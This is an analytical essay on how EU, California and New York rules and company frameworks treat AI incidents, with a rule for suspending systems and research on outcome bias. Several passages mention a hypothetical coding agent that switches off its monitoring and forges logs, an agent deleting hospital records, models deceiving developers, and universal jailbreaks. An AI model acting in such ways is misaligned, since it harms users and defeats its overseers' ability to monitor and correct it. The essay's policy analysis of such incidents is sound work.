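A near miss does not count as a reportable incident, but a breach of rights can, even if nobody is injured. An example is a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for ranking emergency calls, must report serious incidents. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, they normally have at most 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, so the Act requires a provider to re-examine its system, but only after a serious incident. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches, because device law has its own rules on injuries.

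The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an "early warning system" as one aim of these reports. The warning may come early enough to help other users of the same product, but only after the first victim has been harmed.

### Two separate duties in the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. That part requires developers to report serious incidents and, separately, to keep the model's safety report up to date.

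The deadline for an incident report depends on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

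The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer must also analyse the cause, including any safeguard that failed, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The row on cybersecurity comes closest to covering harmless events. Suppose a thief has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but not yet used them. The Code appears to require a report within five days. But where the Code and the AI Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. The Act's list of harms does not mention security breaches, so a developer could argue that an unused copy has not done serious harm to anyone's property.

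The other duty concerns the Model Report, which a developer gives to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or escaping human control, are acceptable, so the report is close to a safety case. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".

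This trigger does not require harm. The Code's examples include near misses and developments that undermine the validity of the developer's tests. The incident may also involve a similar model from another company. For example, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, a competitor could have had grounds to update its own report if its safety argument relied on the same kind of isolated test environment.

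A developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is a ground for an update. Suppose a developer writes that its justification fails if anyone finds a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours. A friendly researcher who finds one in 20 hours then triggers the duty to update. The developer must carry out a full new risk assessment, revise the document, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

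Under Measure 7.6, the developer decides for itself whether its justification still holds, and it could write conditions that almost nothing would meet. It also has only to finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". The Code limits the delay by requiring an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

The wording also doesn't make clear how many near misses call for an update. Measure 7.6 lists near misses as an example without qualification, so under a strict reading it might require an update after every one. A separate measure on the company's overall safety framework mentions only near misses "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are unacceptable. Reading Measure 7.6 with the same limit is more workable for companies investigating thousands of incidents, most of them harmless.

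The same measure applies to process claims. At least once a year, the developer must assess its framework and record any failure to follow it. If the framework requires two people to review each release, a skipped review belongs in that assessment even if the release caused no trouble.

### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

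Legislators narrowed the definition before passing the bill. The table compares a July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

| Event | July version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
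| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Same exception, and reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm | Reportable; threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Reportable; threshold of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion |

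The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that these changes were among several meant to address opponents' concerns, and that some categories were now limited to incidents that "actually result in harm".

If spies copy the weights of a company's best model, the company does not have to file an incident report with California until somebody is hurt. Whether an injury is reportable also depends as much on its cause as on its severity. A company must report a broken arm if a model that has escaped its developer's control causes it, but does not have to report a shooting that killed eight people merely because the attacker had used a chatbot.

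Deception is the only category that does not require harm. An event counts because of what it demonstrates about future risk, which brings the law close to considering evidential weight. But the conditions are strict. If a coding agent switches off its monitoring and forges the logs to hide this, that is deception, but the developer could still argue that an agent doing harmless office work has not raised the risk of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. If the agent switches off the monitoring openly, the category does not apply because the agent has not deceived anyone.

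The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore rely on this exception if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 doesn't directly require a developer to revise its safety argument after an incident. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover how the company updates it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" seems to allow a framework with no such criteria. But if a company promises in its framework to reassess a model after a serious jailbreak, the law requires it to keep that promise.

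Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A harmless failure inside the company may appear in these summaries if it changed the assessment.

Another provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer is protected if it honestly believed a claim that a jailbreak later refutes. The developer would have a much weaker defense if it repeated the claim after confirming the jailbreak. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty under the law at $1 million per violation.

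### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. In the June 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), some harmless events counted as safety incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These events included the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", theft of a model's weights, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. This wording came closer to evidential weight than anything in the enacted California law, although it concerned the risk of critical harm rather than the developer's claims.

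Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four categories of incident as California's law, so a failed safeguard alone is no longer a reportable incident.

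New York has a stricter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has, so the developer can't wait until its investigation is complete. It still needs reason to believe that the event fits one of the four categories, three of which require actual harm.

Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's regulator can make rules under its law, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. New York may therefore find it easier to clarify what "materially increased" risk means.

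### What reopens a company's own risk assessment

SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, so their wording matters. Companies revise these frameworks often, and the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the incident.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it checks that evidence and reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. A bypass that causes no harm can be enough to trigger this review. OpenAI also reassesses a model after a major change in how people can use it, such as a release of its weights.

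The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for updating a model's safety case after release. New red-teaming results or changes in the company's view of the threats can lead to an update, even if no harm has occurred.

Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule lets staff include a harmless error without first persuading anyone that it is serious. But an error discovered just after one report may wait months for the next. For urgent cases, Anthropic has also promised, as described earlier, to move quickly on public universal jailbreaks and to notify the US government of serious ones.

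### Two incidents under the same rules

Two invented incidents show how far the rules differ.

In one afternoon, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets past every safeguard on requests about biological weapons. The developer had claimed that finding one would take experts 2,000 hours. The researcher tells only the developer, and nobody misuses the technique.

**The missed call.** An emergency call centre in the EU uses a tool built on the same developer's model to rank calls. The tool ranks a call about a heart attack too low, and the caller dies. Such mistakes remain within a limit that the call centre and its regulator accepted beforehand.

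| Rules | The jailbreak | The missed call |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, once it applies | No report | Report within 10 days, then investigation and correction |
| EU Code, incident reports | No report | Initial report within 10 days |
| EU Code, Model Report | New risk assessment and updated report | Probably no update |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No report | No report |
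| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Probably a report within 72 hours | No report |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Review of the safeguards | Probably no review |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Probably an updated safety case | Probably no update |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Probably a discussion in the next risk report | Probably none |

The two duties in the Code lead to opposite results. A single death requires an incident report even if everyone expected some deaths, but it probably doesn't undermine the Model Report, which is about large-scale risks. The jailbreak undermines the Model Report because the developer greatly overestimated the effort attackers would need.

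Neither American law covers either incident, because the model deceived nobody and one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 also did not require Anthropic to report the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The US government learned of it from Amazon instead.

### The case for and against harm thresholds

Companies need to know what the law requires of them, and a death is easier to recognise than a weakened safety argument. Two honest engineers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has "materially undermined" a safety report. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a company should have concluded that it had, and much easier to prove that the company failed to report a death.

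Harm thresholds also keep the number of reports manageable. If companies sent a regulator 20,000 harmless incidents a year and each took two hours to read, reading them would occupy more than 20 full-time staff. The regulator could miss important reports among the trivial ones, and companies might stop looking for failures they would have to report.

However, harm thresholds are less clear than they seem. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a "serious incident" vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. A provider must also decide whether its system "indirectly" led to a death, which can be as hard as judging a safety argument.

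A more serious objection is that a regulator may receive no reports until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, so California could infer little about how well safeguards work from a first summary that lists no incidents. The state would not learn from incident reports that researchers had broken the same safeguard at three companies in one month if nobody was hurt and no model had deceived its developer.

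*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It distinguishes holding companies responsible for harm from learning how to prevent it. One system rarely does both well, because people are less willing to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation therefore has a separate voluntary scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity.

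Lawmakers could keep harm thresholds for AI incident reports that may lead to penalties, and set up a confidential channel for near misses and failed safeguards. A purely voluntary channel would miss companies that prefer to stay silent, so lawmakers could add a modest requirement that developers report the number of confirmed bypasses every three months, along with the safety claims they affected. Regulators could then ask for details of the few that matter without needing 20,000 separate reports.

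### What is in force in December 2026

Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. But in July the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

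The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies that signed the Code can use it to meet those duties. The Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports. Developers must publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so an outsider may never learn that a jailbreak led to an update.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) has a web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. In August 2026 the page showed no incident figures. The office must produce anonymised summaries every year from 1 January 2027.

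New York's amended law takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its first annual report is not due until January 2028.

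## Which measure should decide the response

Most AI laws require a company to act after serious harm, while the European Code of Practice also requires it to act when the argument in its safety report no longer holds. Choosing between such rules requires knowing what each response is meant to achieve. Rules could base every response on direct harm, base every response on how much the incident undermines safety claims, or use different measures for different responses.

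### The case for direct harm

Those who would base the response on harm argue that the point of responding to incidents is to prevent harm, and that people can see and count it. A doctor can certify a death and a company can add up its losses, whereas the evidential weight of a jailbreak depends on a starting confidence in the safety claim and a rival hypothesis, both of which somebody has to choose. A rule that makes companies pay for every injury also gives them a reason to prevent injuries, even if no regulator ever reads their safety cases.

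Results can also be a fair clue to how good a decision was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) points out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so someone who has heard only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision. The paper adds that judging by results makes particular sense when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their judges about what they knew. An AI developer holds most of the records of an incident and has a commercial interest in how they look, so outsiders have some reason to trust the number of victims more than the developer's account.

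The best objection to letting harm decide the response is that harm depends partly on luck. In the earlier near miss, an AI agent deleted a hospital's patient records one night, and a technician restored them from that evening's backup. Under that rule, nobody has to repair the agent, and it may do the same next month at a hospital whose last backup is three weeks old.

Basing the response on harm can also make a regulator act when it shouldn't. If a screening tool misses 10 of every 100 tumours and radiologists miss 15, a regulator that withdraws the tool after the first death causes five more missed tumours in every 100.

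### The case for evidential weight

A response can only affect the future, because it can't undo harm that has already happened. An incident helps people predict the future through its evidential weight. Investigators should therefore base the response on what they have learned from the incident, not on the number of victims.

A response cannot change the past, but it can still reduce the harm an incident causes. If an agent deleted a hospital's patient records last night, some of the consequences are still to come. A patient whose allergy is no longer on record may get the wrong drug next week, and the hospital can prevent that by phoning her. Compensation can also reduce the hardship ahead for a family that has lost an income.

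A more serious objection is that evidential weight ignores how much depends on the claim. The rude limerick in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 82 and lowered confidence in a claim about casual users from 90% to 10%. Another incident might have a ratio of only 10 and lower confidence that a chatbot cannot help anyone make nerve gas from 99.9% to 99%. If evidential weight alone decided the response, the engineers would work on the limerick first.

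Evidential weight also measures how much an incident changes confidence, not how much confidence remains. If everyone already knows a safeguard is broken, they learn almost nothing from another bypass, but they still have to replace the safeguard.

### Matching each response to a measure

The third position is that responses do different jobs, so each should depend on the feature of the incident that affects how much good it would do. Compensation does more good the more the victims have lost. A correction to the safety case is worth making if the incident has made a claim less credible. Suspending a system helps only if the system would otherwise do harm, so that decision depends on expected future harm, which is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the harm expected if it is.

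| Response | What should decide it | After a harmless bypass | After a death at a rate accepted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | Direct harm | Nobody needs it. | The family gets help and an explanation. |
| Revising the safety case | Evidential weight | The developer withdraws or narrows the failed claim. | The developer adds the death to the record, and the claim may stand. |
| Containment and repair | Expected future harm that the measure prevents, compared with its cost | Engineers block the prompt, and do more if the claim protects against something serious. | Engineers make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. |
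| Suspension | Expected future harm, compared with the cost of suspending | Only if the stakes are high. | Usually not. |

Redress should depend on direct harm, because victims have the same needs whether or not the incident surprised anyone. A family still has to pay for a funeral even if the death met all five tests for accepted risk. How much each party should pay depends on who caused the harm. That may take years to settle, but a company can pay for urgent care first and argue about liability afterwards.

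An incident's evidential weight should decide how the developer revises the safety case, even if the failed claim puts nobody in danger today, because more could depend on the same claim in the developer's next model. If confidence in a claim falls from 90% to 85%, the developer need only record the incident and the new figure. If it falls to 10%, the developer has to drop the claim. Evidence can also strengthen a claim, as the crash record did in the earlier example.

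Containment is often so easy that nobody needs to calculate whether it is justified. Blocking one circulating prompt takes an engineer a few minutes and inconveniences hardly anyone, so even a small expected harm justifies it. Suspension can be very disruptive, so it is worth calculating whether the expected harm justifies it.

The best objection to matching responses to measures is that it gives an organisation more excuses. After a harmless bypass it can say that nobody was hurt, and after a death it can say that the rate was acceptable. But each excuse applies only to some responses. The fact that nobody was hurt is a good reason not to pay compensation, but it doesn't justify keeping a false claim in the safety case. An organisation can guard against such excuses by agreeing before any incident which measure decides each response, and by making a different person responsible for each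 one.

Even so, a court can more easily enforce a rule such as "report every death". Matching works best inside a company, or for a regulator with enough technical staff to check the company's estimates.

### A rule for suspension

Suppose an AI assistant brings its users benefits worth $30,000 a week. If its main safety claim is true, it also causes $10,000 of harm a week, which the developer and its regulator accepted beforehand, so suspending it would cost a net $20,000 a week. If the claim is false, the assistant causes a further $50,000 of harm a week.

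Measured in thousands of dollars, the assistant is worth 20 a week if the claim is true and 20 − 50 = −30 if it is false. If *p* is the probability that the claim is false, its expected value is 20 − 50*p*. This is negative once 50*p* exceeds 20, which gives a simple rule:

suspend if (probability that the claim is false) × (weekly loss if it is false) > (weekly cost of suspension)

The table applies the rule to the harmless bypass and the crash record. The probabilities come from the earlier examples, but the losses and costs are made up.

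| Situation | Probability that the claim is false | Weekly loss if it is false | Expected weekly loss | Weekly cost of suspension | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bypass | 10% | 50 | 5 | 20 | No |
| After the bypass | 90% | 50 | 45 | 20 | Yes |
| After the same bypass, with low stakes | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 20 | No |
| After 120 million miles with one death | 3% | 50 | 1.5 | 20 | No |

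With a loss of 50, the developer should suspend the assistant once the probability that the claim is false passes 40%, because the expected loss then exceeds the 20 lost by suspending it. With a loss of 5, no evidence could justify suspension, because the expected loss is only 5 even if the claim is certainly false. The developer must still correct a false claim about limericks, even if it costs no one money.

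The calculation counts the death in the last row only as evidence, not as a loss, because suspension cannot undo it. The record as a whole, including the death, made the company's claim more credible. At a probability of 3%, the rule would favour suspension only if the weekly loss exceeded about 670.

People who disagree about the probability sometimes still reach the same decision. Someone who began 99% confident in the claim would put the probability that it is false at 45% after the bypass, but the expected loss would be 22.5, which still exceeds 20. The number of attempts matters more than initial confidence. If people made 1,000 attempts before one succeeded, the probability is only 15% and the expected loss is 7.5, so the assistant should stay online.

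In the Fable 5 dispute, the cautious official in the earlier example put the chance that the safeguards were weak at 26%, while the less worried reader put it at 12%. By this rule, the official should favour suspension if weak safeguards would do more than about four times as much harm per week as suspension, and the other reader should favour it if they would do more than about eight times as much. Both would favour suspension if weak safeguards did ten times as much harm, and neither would if they did only twice as much. So the two could have made progress by comparing their estimates of these harms, even without agreeing on how to read the Amazon report.

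### Refining the rule

Suspension is rarely the only option. After the bypass, suspending the assistant prevents an expected loss of 45 but causes a loss of 20, for a net gain of 25. Suppose a new classifier would prevent 80% of the expected loss, or 36, but cause users a loss of 3 a week by wrongly blocking requests. Its net gain is 33, so it is better than suspension. Even if the expected loss were only 5, the classifier would prevent slightly more loss than it causes. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a measure of this kind. If building the classifier takes two weeks, though, the developer should suspend the assistant in the meantime.

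The developer should also repeat the calculation when new evidence comes in. If a week of testing gives a result that is 70 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability that the claim is false falls from 90% to about 11%. The expected loss falls to 5.7, so the developer can restore the service.

The weekly loss has to include harm that comes later. Someone who gets a working virus from the assistant this week can use it months later, so suspending the assistant next week will not prevent that attack. But if an attacker needs the assistant's help for months, leaving it online for a few days of testing may add little harm.

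Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose that, if a claim about safeguards is false, a disaster costing $10 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each week. The expected loss is then $100,000 a week. If suspending costs $20,000 and we ignore smaller losses, the developer should suspend once the probability that the claim is false passes 20%. If the weekly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the limit is 2%. Nobody can measure such a chance well enough to choose between these limits. A regulator may therefore prefer to cap the probability of a catastrophe and require the developer to show that the probability stays below the cap.

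The decision also depends on who weighs the harm of suspending a system against the harm of leaving it running. A developer may count its own lost revenue as a cost of suspension and give little weight to harm to strangers. A regulator should count what users lose when they switch to the next best tool, which may be much less than the developer earns. If suspending a fleet of robotaxis puts passengers into more dangerous cars, the expected injuries also count as harm from the suspension.

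### Experiments on outcome bias

To apply such a rule, reviewers have to ignore how an incident happened to turn out, except where the outcome is evidence. Experiments suggest people find this hard.

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student read two versions of this case, at separate points in the list, which differed only in whether the operation succeeded or the man died. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They already knew the odds, so they learned nothing more about the decision from the outcome, but their average rating was 0.85 when the man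 lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when they turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their own ratings showed the bias too.

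Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles, in which 40 people judged choices such as a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 on average after learning that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 after learning that he would have won.

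Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. They had published their plan for the analysis in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The average ratings, on the original scale from −3 to 3, again depended on the outcome:

| Who decided to operate | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference in standard deviations |
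|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original paper and records it as successful. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports the same bias among 46 people who judged parents' decisions in four dilemmas.

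Most of the students asked in Baron and Hershey's heart experiment said outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment, but only 44 people in the replication did. Those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 compared with 0.96), although the size of the effect is uncertain in such a small group. Most of the other participants there thought outcomes should count. So telling reviewers to avoid outcome bias may not be enough, because many of them won't regard it as a mistake.

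The replication used a single medical scenario, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be among engineers who investigate AI incidents. Neither version of the experiment had a group that never learned the outcome, so it is also unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

A company could reduce the problem by hiding the outcome from assessors at first. They would read a description of what failed and what the developer knew, then estimate the probability that the claim is false and the loss if it is, before learning whether anyone was hurt. Aiyer and colleagues mention a similar remedy for scientific journals, which can judge a study's methods before anyone sees its results. They cite an experiment in which reviewers were more willing to publish a fabricated paper with positive results than an otherwise identical paper without them. Hiding the outcome won't work after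 a widely reported death, but most AI incidents are not well known.

### Experiments on near misses

Outcome bias also makes people too lenient when a failure does no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented a failure, or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and significantly different ones after a failure.

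In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. The analysis suggests that those who knew felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. They may therefore not have been treating the near miss as evidence of safety, though surviving one can be weak evidence. Similarly, engineers could correctly calculate that a claim is 90% likely to be false and still feel no urgency because the chatbot had produced only a limerick. This is a reason to fix the limit for suspension in advance, so that the decision doesn't depend on how worried anyone feels.

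Later studies found similar effects. According to Newswise, a press release service, the same researchers and Matthew Cronin found that professional risk experts and the public both took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who had been lucky in predicting coin tosses took bigger risks on later tosses, although past luck does not improve the odds of predicting a fair coin.

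*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four studies that extend the near-miss finding but are not exact replications of the original experiments. People who thought more abstractly were harsher in judging a manager who was responsible for a near miss. Those who focused on the details of the case neglected the base rate, which is how often such situations end badly. An incident report could therefore start with the base rate, since "This safeguard failed in 40 of 10,000 tests" may be harder to dismiss than a story about one harmless prompt.

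The way an event is described also affects how people judge the risk. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people underestimated later dangers if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says these researchers call a near miss "resilient" if people see the escape as a sign of strength and "vulnerable" if they see it as a sign of weakness. An engineer could report that "the classifier blocked the answer" or that "the model wrote a working exploit, and only the classifier kept it from the user". Both may be true, but a reader learns only from the second that one protection, the model's own refusal, had failed.

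Managers can encourage staff to notice near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* draws on NASA's reports of anomalies in unmanned missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety and when more was at stake in the project, and laboratory experiments supported both effects. But a company that gets few reports from its low-stakes projects may miss useful evidence, because an agent that ignores instructions while sorting holiday photos may later do the same in a hospital.

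### The cost of following up refuted claims

A large developer may confirm hundreds of bypasses a year, most of them trivial. If it had to investigate every one, it would have fewer people for the dangerous ones.

Correcting a claim takes much less work than investigating a failure. If a developer confirms 500 bypasses a year and spends ten minutes recording each one under the claim it affects, the recording takes about 83 hours a year. Many bypasses will affect the same few claims, so the developer can correct each of those claims once. It can reserve full investigations for failures with a high expected harm or a cause nobody understands.

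NHS England made a similar choice when it dropped its harm threshold for investigations. According to Patient Safety Learning, hospitals can now learn from incidents that the old threshold would have excluded. The change is a precedent for setting priorities this way, although nobody has yet shown that it prevents more harm.

A developer could abuse this freedom by recording a serious bypass as trivial. An outside reviewer could check for that by reading a random sample of the short entries and reproducing a few of the bypasses.

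### Claims too weak to fail

If developers face burdensome consequences when one of their claims is refuted, they have a reason to claim as little as possible. A developer that promises only to "take reasonable steps" against misuse will probably never have to withdraw the promise.

The suspension rule removes some of this advantage, because a weak claim permits more harm even when it is true. The assistant in the example brings benefits of 30 a week, and its original claim limited the accepted harm to 10. Suppose the developer now claims only that the harm stays below 35. Hardly any incident will refute this, but the assistant could do nearly 35 of harm a week, more than its benefits, without breaking the claim. The claim therefore gives no reason to allow the assistant on the market. To justify its release, the developer has to make a stronger claim, which an incident can refute.

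This works only if someone who can block a release checks how much harm the claim permits. If the developer gives no figure, a regulator can assume the most harm the claim's wording allows until the developer supplies one.

Matching responses to measures also makes it easier for developers to be honest. They would soon stop making precise claims if every refuted claim led to a fine. When a developer only has to correct a low-stakes claim that fails, making a precise claim is little riskier than making a vague one.

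### Public demands after a death

After a death, people may want a system withdrawn regardless of the calculation's result. Outcome bias probably explains part of this demand, but there can be good reasons for it too.

In the first days, nobody may know whether the death fell within the accepted risk. If witnesses say that a robotaxi drove through a red light, a dangerous software fault may be likely enough to justify a suspension until investigators have read the car's logs. The suspension should end if the logs show that the light was green.

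If the investigation confirms that the system performed as claimed and people still object, they are objecting to the level of risk. They are entitled to do so, since the definition of tolerable risk refers to society's current values. If a city decides that it no longer accepts one death per 100 million miles, it should apply the new limit to every company. Banning only the company whose car was in the crash, while allowing a competitor with the same expected death rate, would reward the competitor for its luck.

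Ignoring public anger can also cause harm. If patients stop attending screening because they no longer trust the software, doctors will find fewer tumours. A regulator should count that loss, but suspension is not the only way to prevent it. Promptly helping the family and publishing an explanation of what happened may do more to restore trust than an unjustified suspension.

### Severe harm as evidence about the stakes

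The suspension rule treats the weekly loss as known, but a severe incident may show that the estimate was far too low. Direct harm therefore has a legitimate role in decisions about suspension.

Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to explain when an outcome is informative. Drawing a few cards helps to estimate how many are red if nobody knows the number, but it teaches nothing if everyone knows that the deck is ordinary and each card goes back after the draw. A fatal car crash is closer to the ordinary deck, because everyone already knew that crashes can kill. A chatbot's part in a new kind of fraud is closer to the unknown deck, since early estimates of the damage may be little more than guesses.

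Suppose the weekly loss of 50 came from an estimate that criminals would misuse the assistant five times a week, costing $10,000 each time. One misuse later costs a victim $400,000. If investigators conclude that 1 misuse in 20 will be that expensive, the average cost rises to $29,500 and the weekly loss to about 148. For the bypass that took 1,000 attempts, which gave a 15% probability that the claim is false, the expected loss rises from 7.5 to about 22. This exceeds the suspension cost of 20, so the developer should suspend the assistant, although the probability that the claim is false has not changed.

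A mild outcome is weak evidence that the stakes are low. If 1 misuse in 20 causes a very large loss, the other 19 look just like the misuses the developer expected.
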